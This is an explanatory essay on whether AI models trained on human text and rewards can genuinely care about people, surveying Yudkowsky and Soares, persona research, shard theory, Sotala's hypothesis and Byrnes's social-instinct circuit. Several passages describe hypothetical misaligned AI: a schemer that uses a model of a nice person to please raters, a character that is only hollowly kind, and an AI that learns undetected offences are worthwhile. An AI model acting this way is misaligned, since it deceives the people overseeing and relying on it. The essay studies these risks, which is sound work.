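However, shared representations are not enough for empathy. A novelist can use the same concept of grief for her hero and her villain without grieving for either. For a model to have empathy in Soares's sense, its representation of a user's distress would also have to affect the model as distress affects a person, such as by motivating it to end the distress. Shared machinery is not enough to produce care in people either. A con artist has the same kind of brain as the woman he is robbing, and he may well use it to work out how she feels without caring about her.

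### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument about human data in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also in the supplement. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk. Even if someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments won't make her drunk, because drunkenness would muddle her thinking and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Likewise, a model that learns to predict kind people need not become kind.

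People sometimes predict anger by letting a part of themselves get angry. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this works because all humans share the same basic brain structure. A language model doesn't start with that shared structure and has to learn from scratch to predict many different people. They see no reason why becoming angry would be the best way for it to predict anger. An unsure forecaster also usually keeps track of several possibilities at once, which is different from living through one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company training an AI on all the kind words humanity has written, and admit that the result might make them cry, but write that "it wouldn't be real".

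The argument is strong for a system that only predicts. Suppose nine in ten messages that open with a certain warm greeting go on to offer help, and one in ten goes on to ask for bank details. Pretraining penalises a network by −log p, so one that assigns 0.9 to help and 0.1 to the request has an average penalty, using natural logarithms, of

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.33

If it leans towards kindness and assigns 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the average penalty is

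−0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01 ≈ 0.47

A good predictor has to predict accurately what a con artist will say or do. If any kindness of its own affected its predictions, they would become less accurate, so training would correct that bias.

It is less clear that kindness resembles drunkenness. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist called Simplicia compares kindness to clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Researchers trained small networks to predict the answers to such sums and found that the networks arranged the numbers in a circle and used its geometry to work out the answers. The networks had learned to predict arithmetic by doing it. A pessimist called Doomimir replies that doing arithmetic takes only the knowledge needed to predict the answers, whereas being drunk or being nice involves something more.

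If caring requires a feeling, a network may well be able to predict what caring people write without having that feeling, just as it can predict what drunk people write without being drunk. If caring means that another person's welfare guides a system's choices, it is more like a method of reasoning, which a network can learn from examples. Even then, a network that can work out what a caring person would choose must also use the answer to make its own choices. Pretraining trains it to do so only when it is predicting text written by a caring person.

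### Whether the trained character is a mask

After post-training, the actress plays one part almost all the time, but *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* argues that this makes no real difference. It gives the example of a man grieving over a parent and an actor who shadows him for a week, until outsiders can't tell which of them is really grieving. Then a doctor offers to cure the parent for a hundred thousand dollars, which is all the man has, and he pays without hesitation. When the doctor makes the actor the same offer, the actor refuses, because copying the man was only a job.

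The actor refuses because he has savings and a life of his own to spend them on. A commenter pointed out that a language model fresh from pretraining has no such life behind the characters it produces. For an assistant to be like the actor, post-training would have to supply the hidden motives. Doomimir thinks it would, because training selects whatever gets approval from human raters, and a system can get approval by working out what a nice person would say and using the answer to please the raters. Its model of a nice person would then be a tool, and he sees no more reason for that tool to take over the system than for your beliefs about what your boss wants to take over your brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes a schemer was already there, using the model of a nice person for its own ends.

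Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how a neural network relates to the assistant character it produces. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention, even though none of the characters had that aim.

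Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of an AI system's actions come from the character. Post-training may teach a network little that is fundamentally new. The network also already has machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and training would tend to adapt this machinery instead of building competing machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they didn't have the impression that the character became a worse guide to behaviour that year, but they remain unsure which view is right.

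One of their experiments tested whether the assistant's preferences appear when the assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect held across 50 versions of the test. Before post-training, the same network gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Dumas suggests that the character was steering the network that runs it. A believer in the shoggoth could say instead that the network had acquired its mask's preferences. On either reading, the network showed the assistant's preferences outside the role, rather than different preferences of its own.

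A model also seems to keep some dispositions of its own when it plays a character. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and compared what a model did in character with what it did in the same situation without the role. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. In the rest, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. But developers commonly train caution into assistants.

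Other researchers doubt that a model has a single character. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares AI models to an accomplished actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster on request. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a middle position, in which post-training makes the assistant a privileged character but leaves the others available. Researchers can also push a model out of its usual role by altering its internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), when Google's Gemma 2 27B was asked to act as a judge, it normally introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant character, it described itself as the gavel and the scale of justice. The steering replaced the assistant with a theatrical character rather than an alien with plans of its own.

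The philosopher David Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than playing it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the things people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Jack Lindsey, one of Marks's co-authors, asked whether a model that continues a transcript in the voice of John F. Kennedy would be realizing Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the two cases differ in how well the role fits the model's situation. A model that took itself for Kennedy could not phone his wife or sign a cheque, and would soon find evidence that it was not Kennedy, whereas a model that takes itself for an AI assistant finds users to help and programs to run, as that role requires.

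This is a good reason to think the assistant is more than one role among many, but it gives more support to the assistant's beliefs about what it is than to its kindness. A model that thought it was president would quickly meet evidence that it was wrong, whereas nothing comparable would expose false kindness as long as users were pleased. Even if the character is what acts, training may have selected a character that only pretends to be kind. A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* worries that developers may reward a character that is "hollowly virtue signaling". Such a system would resemble the con artist even without a shoggoth behind the character.

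Developers may not be able to tell a model's character from its good behavior in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, then put them through identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, so developers have some influence over which values a model learns from the same alignment training.

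### A narrow target

A character might sincerely care about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the right kind of care is a narrow target, and that a very powerful AI that barely missed it would probably be catastrophic. They reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and would therefore leave people a decent share of the future. As an extreme case, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might repeat the same best day forever.

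Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants, among millions of other things, "free people getting what they want", and describe possible outcomes as illustrations rather than forecasts. The AI might grant every wish, including the first one someone makes for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere. Even if it wanted to preserve humans, it might want to edit them first, just as people who love nature might still want to remove its parasites.

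Training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI, and *If AIs are trained on human data* concedes that this improves the odds that the AI will care about people's welfare. It compares the improvement to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos allowed, instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes the odds astronomically better but still hopeless.

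The monkeys type at random, so they are a poor model of training. Simplicia similarly objects to any argument that counts the ways to go wrong. Nearly all possible programs fail to produce fluent English, yet training reliably finds programs that do. Many more functions fit a network's training examples but fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet networks often succeed. Doomimir answers that messy tasks have no single correct solution, and that whatever a network learns will behave strangely in unusual cases, which a powerful AI would seek out. A reader of *Niceness is unnatural* had asked for a direct argument that small differences in its long list of details lead to very different outcomes, since the list matters only if they do.

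The list of bad wishes does show that a phrase such as "what people want" leaves a lot undecided. A model trained on a wide range of text would probably understand why the nematode paradise is a misreading, as most people would. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could understand the phrase perfectly and still pursue something else. Their claim also depends on how much power the AI has. An assistant that cared about the frightened patient in a slightly wrong way might give her tiresome advice, which she could ignore. If a system could remake the world and nobody could correct it, the same small error would shape everyone's lives.

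Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the target is impossible to hit. They argue that an AI robustly motivated to do what people mean would not need a list of every human desire, though they call building one a pipe dream with current methods. They think it is even more important that an AI let people modify it when they discover a mistake, which caring about those people would not by itself guarantee.

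## The argument that human care for one another shows it can be learned

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could easily fail to develop the right kind of care. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope pointed to people as evidence that a general intelligence, a mind able to learn almost any kind of task, can care about others. Many people want good things for a child, a friend or a dog for that being's own sake. Turner and Pope concluded that anyone hoping to build a caring AI should first work out how people come to care. *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of their work, names them as the main developers of shard theory. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

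### A learning process that already works

Their argument has five steps:

1. People are general intelligences, and many of them value others for their own sake. Some even value beings far weaker than themselves.
2. Something causes this, whether or not anyone understands it yet.
3. Genes can't directly encode what such a person cares about, such as her sister's happiness, because she has to learn that concept.
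4. So a learning process within one lifetime produces the care.
5. Researchers can study that process and perhaps reproduce it in an AI.

The second step is why Turner and Pope would rather study people than start from a design. Helpful people exist, so there must be an explanation of how they came about, but nobody knows whether a design such as the assistance game would produce a helpful machine. Turner compares starting from a design to asking a friend about your lost phone and being told to search an exact latitude and longitude, with no reason given. He also imagines an alien who says its people solved this problem long ago by using crude rewards to train computers made of protein. The alien has forgotten the details but can leave a few billion of the computers behind. A sensible researcher would take them apart to see how they worked.

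One critic replied that people often treat animals badly, and blamed the difference in power. That difference matters most for whether care would last in a very capable AI. But the argument's first step, that care can be learned, requires only that some people care about the weak, as many parents, pet owners and vegans do.

People are also evidence that a learner can come to value something it never observes directly, which Wentworth considered hard to arrange. Suppose one button would make your dog happy but convince you it was miserable, and another would make it miserable but convince you it was happy. Most dog owners would press the first. They also keep loving the dog when their concept of it changes, as when they learn that it consists of cells. One sceptic answered that human values shift more than people admit. The sceptic argued that wanting sex and wanting children largely went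 together until contraception separated them, and that people then described whichever desire they kept as what they had valued all along. The sceptic has a point, but people's values still survive most changes in their concepts, and no one knows how to design a system whose values do the same.

### Why genes cannot contain a sister

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) defends the third step, which many people would doubt because sympathy and parental love look inborn. The paper compares genes with AI developers. Developers who want an AI to value trees might plan to read from its network how many trees it believes there are, and reward it for a high number. But before training, nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form or what pattern of activity will represent it, so nobody can write a program to read that number.

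Turner thinks the same obstacle limits what genes can do. A person's learned concepts are probably in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks starts out with random connections. Even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person. Genes therefore can't lay down in advance a circuit that fires only when a woman thinks about her sister's happiness, or one that fires only when she thinks somebody is swindling her. They can do it for simple sensory signals, because the nerves from the eye enter the brain at predictable places. Turner readily accepts an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

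One objection is that concepts may form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place for thoughts about people would check the wrong place in their brains, yet blind people care about others.

Turner sees three possibilities. Genes may have overcome the obstacle in a way that AI developers could copy, they may have overcome it in a way that developers couldn't copy, or they may not have overcome it, in which case human values arise by some less direct route. He favours the last. At first he gave a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised it to 8% after a conversation and then cut it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about chicks' pecking, which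 had looked like a plain instinct until a researcher traced it to movements they make inside the egg.

Three per cent is probably too low, because genes could attach a reward to a concept without specifying where it is in the brain. One commenter suggested that genes could encode examples, such as a few pictures of trees, and that once the brain had developed, a search would find the neuron that responded to them most strongly. Another suggested that an infant's brain could store the face it sees most often, usually that of a biological or adoptive parent. Turner accepted that genes could do this but doubted that it would pick out the learned concept of family.

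A later reviewer of Turner's essay objected more broadly that circuits for fear and other bodily states evolved long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals those circuits produce. The thought of an armed stranger would then trigger fear without any circuit having to search for that thought. Turner asked for evidence that this works for abstract concepts.

In each of these proposals, people learn the concept of a sister from experience rather than inheriting it in their genes, and an inborn signal gives it value. The fourth step of the argument therefore still holds, but the inborn signal plays a larger role than Turner's title might suggest.

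Evidence that values are heritable doesn't refute the fourth step either, because genes can affect how someone learns without specifying what they learn. *The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences between people. Turner replies to this kind of criticism that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution probably never encoded mathematics in the genome.

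One commenter on that critique guessed that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. A person has roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or about four billion connections per gene, so learning must supply nearly all the detail. The inborn part can still matter, because those few thousand lines might determine whether a person learns to care for others or to exploit them.

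### Birds, aircraft and ten bits

The fifth step, from studying the process to reproducing it, rests partly on an analogy with flight. No bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that use the same aerodynamic principles can lift hundreds of tons. The Wright brothers didn't have to reproduce the evolution of birds to build an airplane. Similarly, the principles by which people come to care about others might work in minds far more capable than ours.

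The Wright brothers learned a principle from birds but still had to find a mechanism. Wilbur concluded from watching birds that they roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips. The brothers then puzzled over how to build a wing that did this, until Wilbur idly twisted a long cardboard box. Nobody has yet extracted even a principle from human care. One reader compared Turner and Pope's advice to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but doesn't help anyone who has no way to get it out. A supporter replied that physicists had tried very hard to tap nuclear energy, whereas alignment researchers had hardly tried to learn from people.

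People vary enormously in how much they care about others. Critics treat this as a sign that the human process is unreliable, but one defender of the argument called it a reason for optimism. Suppose you pick the most caring of 1,000 people. This takes about as much selection as ten successive choices that each halve the group, since

log₂(1000) ≈ 10

or ten bits. If human care had already reached its limit, the defender argued, people would differ very little. Since so little selection finds someone far more caring than the average, the process that produces care must have room to produce more.

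The variation in how much people care shows that the average person is well below what human brains can achieve, but not how much care the process could produce. The table gives the expected score of the most caring person in groups of different sizes if care followed a bell curve, as height does. Scores are in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average.

| People to choose from | Bits of selection | Expected top score |
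|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 33 | 6.4 |

The first ten bits raise the score by 3.2 and the next ten by only 1.7. People vary in how much they care, as they do in height, but variation in height doesn't show that a person could grow to ten metres. Even the most caring person would have a human brain and a human upbringing, and would know people who could stop her if she went wrong.

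Selection also has to rely on how caring people appear. If the correlation between apparent and actual care were 0.5, the person who appeared most caring out of 1,000 would on average be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in actual care. People who are good at faking care would also rank highly. The defender instead wanted to understand what makes some people more caring, so that developers could strengthen it. This would avoid the limits of selection, but nobody has that understanding.

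### From predicting what people want to wanting it

Turner and Pope's argument needs some learning process that produces care, without saying in detail which one. Kaj Sotala proposed a candidate in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), partly in answer to Soares's *Niceness is unnatural*. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Living among other people requires constantly simulating what they want and how they would react.
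2. Caring about someone is running such a simulation of her and also valuing, for its own sake, her getting what it predicts she wants.
3. So any mind capable of social life already has most of what care requires.
4. An AI that follows instructions well also has to simulate what people want.
5. So such an AI has most of what care requires, and making it care may be fairly easy.

People can simulate each other without caring about each other, which is why the second premise adds something to simulation. When two people carry a table across a room, each usually takes the end that keeps their combined walk short, without discussing it. A despot carrying the table with his servant would take the nearer end and leave the servant to walk further. The two may hate each other, but each still has to predict what the other will do.

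Sotala explains the addition with the example of a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no interest in the dolls himself, but when he hears that she has a new one, imagining her pleasure makes him happy. If he saw a doll she might like, he would enjoy telling her about it. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know, so that he could go on pleasing her. His goal depends on what she wants, so he has a reason to correct his beliefs about it.

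The hypothesis is about people's values more than their welfare. Sotala would want his friend to have her dolls because she wants them, whether or not they improved her life. He grants that people sometimes override the wishes of a young child or someone with a mental illness, expecting that person to be grateful later. Cultures disagree about when this is right, and the hypothesis doesn't settle the question.

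Sotala agrees with Soares that accidents of evolution shaped the rules for when people feel kindness rather than envy or fear. But he thinks kindness itself is a simple motive, and that an AI could have it without the rules that lead people to betray one another.

He notes that infants show some desire to fulfil others' wishes, and that animals learn faster once they realise that someone is training them and begin to guess what the trainer wants. The animal example is weak evidence for the second premise, because an animal may guess what the trainer wants only to get a reward.

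### The small addition

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that Sotala's reasoning would prove too much. A capable AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, so someone could just as well say that developers need only add a small component that makes the AI value that concept. In both cases, he wrote, the small component "is the rub", since nobody has said what it is, how it works or whether it would keep working in unfamiliar situations.

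Sotala answered that valuing what others want probably has a shorter and more natural description than valuing any one specific concept. Language once seemed too complex to learn, but large networks learned it from enough text, and care might turn out to be similar. Perhaps only a small change in the reward function separates a system that predicts and pursues its own well-being from one that does the same for others. He said he didn't know what the change was and hoped research such as Byrnes's would find it.

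Byrnes replied that the representations Sotala had in mind were probably already present in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and much more fully than in a human toddler. Yet on Sotala's own account, even infants have the motive to care. If so, a mind that predicts people does not come to care about them just by understanding them better. Con artists are further evidence of this, since they understand their victims without caring about them. Sotala's third premise may be true if it means that most of the parts are in place, but the missing part could still be hard to supply.

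The missing part could also come out slightly wrong. A commenter described two motives that would look like Sotala's in a weak system. The first is to maximise, over time, how fully the world satisfies whatever people want at each moment. Once it was powerful enough, a system with this motive could talk the doll collector into wanting pebbles, which are cheaper. The second is to maximise, over time, how fully the world satisfies what people want now, even if their wants change. A system with this motive would keep giving her dolls long after she was sick of them. Sotala agreed that real niceness is neither of these, because people also want their preferences to keep developing. All three motives would lead to much the same behaviour in a system that could do little more than recommend dolls, so training on that behaviour would not distinguish between them.

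Byrnes thought another way of adding the component might work. Developers could find the activity inside a trained network that represents human flourishing and make it strongly attractive to the system. He compared this to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is the best thing in the world. You would probably look at the moon more often, and you would certainly oppose anyone who planned to blow it up. He found it very hard to predict what a powerful AI would do with such a motive, but he gave it a decent chance of acting well. Under this approach, the system would learn the concept of human flourishing from human data, and developers would then deliberately add the motive to promote it.

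### A recipe with three parts

Another commenter thought that the core of Sotala's mechanism might be extremely simple, and might arise automatically in any agent that has three things:

- Affect: its thoughts feel good or bad, more or less strongly.
- Action guided by affect: it chooses according to how its thoughts about the future feel.
- Shared representations: it uses much the same machinery to think about itself and about others.

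If such an agent imagined its friend getting a papercut, the thought would hurt, as in Soares's account of empathy, and the agent would act to prevent the cut. Its own dislike of pain and the overlap would together produce something like concern for the friend. Some researchers have since trained language models to increase this overlap.

A critic asked why learning wouldn't remove the effect. Let v be how much pain the agent expects when it thinks of a papercut, with 1 for a real one. After each cut, the agent moves v towards the pain r that it actually felt:

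v ← v + α(r − v)

A friend's papercut causes the agent no pain, so r is 0. If α is 0.1, twenty of the friend's cuts in a row reduce v to 0.9²⁰ of its starting value, or about 12%. The agent's own cuts raise v again, but only if it uses the same v for itself and its friend. An agent that can tell whose finger was cut can learn two values, close to 1 for itself and close to 0 for its friend. In this simple model, the agent's concern for its friend would fade as it came to understand other people better.

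The commenter replied that sharing might survive because it saves effort and usually gives good predictions, and because an agent may come to value the concern for its own sake. He conceded that learning weakens parts of it, and that the brain might need some way to recognise empathetic thoughts and leave them uncorrected. The critic doubted that wanting to keep a feeling is enough to keep it. A man who loves a horror film may want the eighth viewing to frighten him as much as the first, but he can't make that happen. If the brain needs a special mechanism, the recipe has a fourth part, which may well be inborn.

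Sotala conceded a related weakness in his own hypothesis. He thinks, as Soares had suggested, that people simulate one another largely by relying on their minds having the same structure, and language models work very differently from brains. He still saw some hope, because language models simulate people fairly well anyway. He also noted that some autistic people build explicit models of what drives others and come to understand them better than people who rely on intuition do.

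One reader saw the example of autism as a reason for doubt, since an AI would be in a far more extreme position and might not need simulation at all. The example shows that people can understand one another in more than one way, but it can't show that the way they do so makes no difference to motivation, because an autistic person who understands a friend by reasoning still has a human brain that lets her care about him.

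### Whose wishes count

Human care also favors some people over others. Most parents would do far more for their own child than for a thousand strangers, and the process that makes people love their families also allows jealousy and hatred of outsiders. The critic in the exchange about the three-part recipe saw no reason to regard concern for others as the default and jealousy and hatred as departures from it.

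Sotala also worried that an AI might attach itself to one person or a small group, much as infants first attach themselves to the wishes of the people who look after them, and have no concern for anyone else. It might then impose that person's or group's values on the world. He suggested that if his hypothesis is right, it could be fairly easy to build an AI that doesn't want to kill everyone, and who builds it would matter more than many people assume.

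Other readers feared the opposite error, in which an AI learns such a general altruism that it counts the preferences of insects as much as those of humans. One commenter argued that "existing humans" is harder to specify than "agents", and gave examples of very altruistic people who neglected those around them for the sake of animals, future generations or gods.

Turner and Pope can reply that they wanted to understand how values form well enough to choose which ones an AI develops, not to copy an average person. That answers the objection that human care is flawed, but it makes the human example much less reassuring, because there is no example of anyone deliberately giving a person a chosen set of values by adjusting how that person learned.

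### From "people learn it" to "human data teaches it"

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that an AI can learn to care from human data. The values a learner ends up with depend on at least three things: how it is built (L), what rewards it (R) and what it experiences (D). The human case establishes that

V(L_human, R_human, D_human life)

often includes care, where V stands for the resulting values. A developer who trains a language model on human text and ratings needs to know about

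V(L_network, R_training, D_human data)

and here all three have changed.

People blind from birth have very different experiences from sighted people, and children grow up in very different cultures, yet care appears among all of them. This suggests that care doesn't depend on any narrow set of experiences. But all these people have human brains and, as far as anyone knows, much the same inborn rewards, so comparing them can't show whether care would form without those.

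Human text also differs from what a child learns from. A girl comes to love her sister by living with her, but novels and letters about sisters mostly come from adults who learned to love long before they wrote. The text records the results of that process in great detail but leaves out most of the process itself. An AI might learn the results without the process, as it learned grammar without babbling. That would require that imitating caring people can produce care, and the human case gives little evidence for or against this. Turner and Pope's argument supports a different plan, in which developers work out which rewards and experiences lead people to care and build their equivalents into training.

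At least one person who works with such models thinks that current training has already gone a long way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, compares what Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want, and calls the choice between them close. This is one insider's impression of one model, and developers had trained that model on far more than text. But if the impression is even roughly right, something in that training helped instill care for others, as inborn rewards and a childhood do in people.

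## The objection that human care rests on built-in social rewards

Turner and Pope argued that people learn to care about one another, but they left open how much this learning depends on innate rewards. Byrnes thinks such rewards are essential. On his account, human care grows out of social drives, innate rewards that depend on how other people seem to feel. A learner without such drives could spend its life among loving people and come to know them very well without caring about any of them.

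An upbringing affects only a learner built to respond to it. Most children play with other children because they want to. In Byrnes's example, a rock in a loving family just sits there. He also considered a system that watches a household through a camera and learns to predict what it will see and hear next. It would say "I'm hungry" when somebody in the house was about to say it. If its designers gave it a hunger signal, training would teach it to ignore that signal because it doesn't help predict anyone else's behavior.

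### A part that learns and a part that rewards

Byrnes's main statement of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and builds a person's world model and desires during her lifetime. The "Steering Subsystem" is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It acts much like a reward function in reinforcement learning, making pain bad and eating when hungry good.

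In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so comes to seem good in itself. Desires last only while they keep predicting reward. Someone who finds a new hobby miserable may try it once more, but probably not ten times. If care is a desire of this kind, it needs some continuing reward, and experience of other people alone is not enough.

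It is hard to explain how innate circuits could reward anything so complicated. Suppose an acquaintance's remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity among neurons that acquired their meaning during your lifetime. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons those will be, as Turner had argued about the concept of a sister. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he adds that saying the brain learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because learning requires a signal that marks right and wrong answers, and some circuit has to produce that signal.

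### How an innate circuit could detect a friend's pain

Turner thought that genes had probably never overcome this obstacle. Byrnes thinks they have, in four steps.

The process starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. People innately react to a skittering spider, for example, but the detector behind this reaction also responds to centipedes and misses a dangerous spider that sits still. Byrnes thinks that similar detectors respond to human faces, voices, gaits and touch, and that they all switch on a single Steering Subsystem signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

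People also care about friends who are miles away, so the signal has to come on even when nobody is there. Byrnes attributes this to small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that learn to predict innate reactions from a person's thoughts. If someone tells you there is a spider behind you, you get nervous before you see it, because a predictor has linked the idea of a spider to the reaction and can trigger it on its own. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the person signal.

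A predictor that learned all the time would learn some useless links. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor, you should learn to fear spiders, not the singer. According to Byrnes, the predictor links the fright to what you are thinking about only after the brainstem has pulled your attention to the spider. Some predictors also learn only while you attend to what is in front of you. They still produce output when you imagine or remember something, but they don't change.

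The last step separates other people's feelings from your own. Normally, your sense of how you feel has to match signals from your body. Byrnes proposes that when the person signal turns on, you stop attending to those bodily signals for a fraction of a second. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings then take on the pattern that fits the person you are thinking about. If he looks miserable, the pattern for misery activates a predictor that learned from your own misery. The Steering Subsystem receives "misery" and "thinking of a person" together. This combination occurs when someone else seems miserable, so genes don't need to specify which neurons represent that person.

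Byrnes's account offers an answer to the critic who said that learning would erase empathy. In the papercut example, α set how much the agent learned from each cut. On this account, the predictor learns only when the agent attends to its own body, so α is zero when the agent thinks about its friend. The friend's cuts would therefore not reduce the agent's concern.

Byrnes calls the result a transient empathetic simulation, though he admits that even this term may overstate what could be only a learned association between a person's face and the idea of stress. It also falls short of everyday empathy, because envy and gloating depend on it as much as kindness does. It can convey only feelings. If you work out that a friend is looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit can respond, because none is connected to saxophones.

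### Four rewards from one circuit

Detecting a friend's pain is not the same as minding it. For that, Byrnes adds what he calls the compassion / spite circuit, which he draws as a diagram. In simplified form, it amounts to

r = p · a · k · f

Here r is the reward. The person signal p is 1 when you are thinking of a person and 0 otherwise, and f is how good that person seems to feel, from −1 to 1. The relation k runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Arousal, a, measures how much seems to be at stake, which is why a boss's mood affects people more than a neighbour's. Eye contact raises arousal, so

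a = a₀(1 + cw)

where w is 1 if the other person is attending to you and 0 if not, and c is a positive number.

The other person's attention also affects what the reward teaches you to want. If your friend is happy while thinking about something else, you learn to want him to be happy. If he is happy while looking at you, you learn to want him to be happy with you. Byrnes therefore gets four kinds of reward from one circuit:

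| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want him to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want him to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want him to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with him |

Compassion and eagerness for approval vary somewhat independently, even though a strong circuit might be expected to increase both. Byrnes explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. A woman who hardly reacts to a face at the edge of her vision, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will receive most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, so she will grow up wanting admiration more than she wants other people to be happy.

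### Comforting a friend

Suppose Ruth walks into a café and sees her friend Joe crying. Let k be 0.8, a₀ be 0.5 and c be 1, values invented to show how the reward would change.

| Moment | f | w | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe is crying and hasn't seen her | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| He looks up at her | −0.6 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.48 |
| She listens, and he calms down | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| He smiles at her gratefully | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.32 |
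| That night, she pictures him sleeping well | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.12 |

Joe's face and voice switch on the person signal, and his misery becomes unpleasant for Ruth, more so when he looks up. As he calms down, the unpleasantness lifts, and the idea of Joe feeling better comes to seem good in itself. Byrnes notes that people often feel better after helping someone than they did before they noticed the problem. Sympathy Reward would explain only the relief, so he attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward. If Joe were a rival, with k at −0.5, Ruth's first glimpse of his tears would give her a small pleasure of 0.15.

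The reward occurs in Ruth's brain, but she comes to want Joe to feel better. On the standard account of altruism, this desire can be real care even though a reward instilled it.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Ruth's last reward came while she was alone and only thinking about Joe. Byrnes considers this the main difference between social drives and the reward functions developers usually write, which depend only on visible behaviour or its results. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, but not to take pride in following them.

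In a more extreme case from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth, and no one will find out. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering would hurt him as immediately as stubbing his toe, even though the aliens have no faces and none of his brain's detectors has ever responded to such an alien. He thinks this happens because the brain learns what a person is while people are present and stops revising what it learned when they are absent. An AI that lost reward only when someone caught it would have no such reason to refuse, and each undetected offence would teach it that offending is worthwhile.

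A reader thought that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing such buttons. He thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and often get caught when they don't. Byrnes replied that he thought he agreed with all of it. He uses human kindness as proof that a mind can have kind motives, not as a claim about how many people have them.

### The state of the evidence

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident that the brain has a learning part and a steering part, fairly confident about the four steps, and much less confident about the compassion / spite circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the person signal or mark someone as friend or enemy. A direct test would be to find the brain's innate face detector and trace its connections. He mentions an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only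 if they were friendly with them, but points out that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing happy squeaks, could explain results like this. His 2026 preprint of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still subtitled "a sketch".

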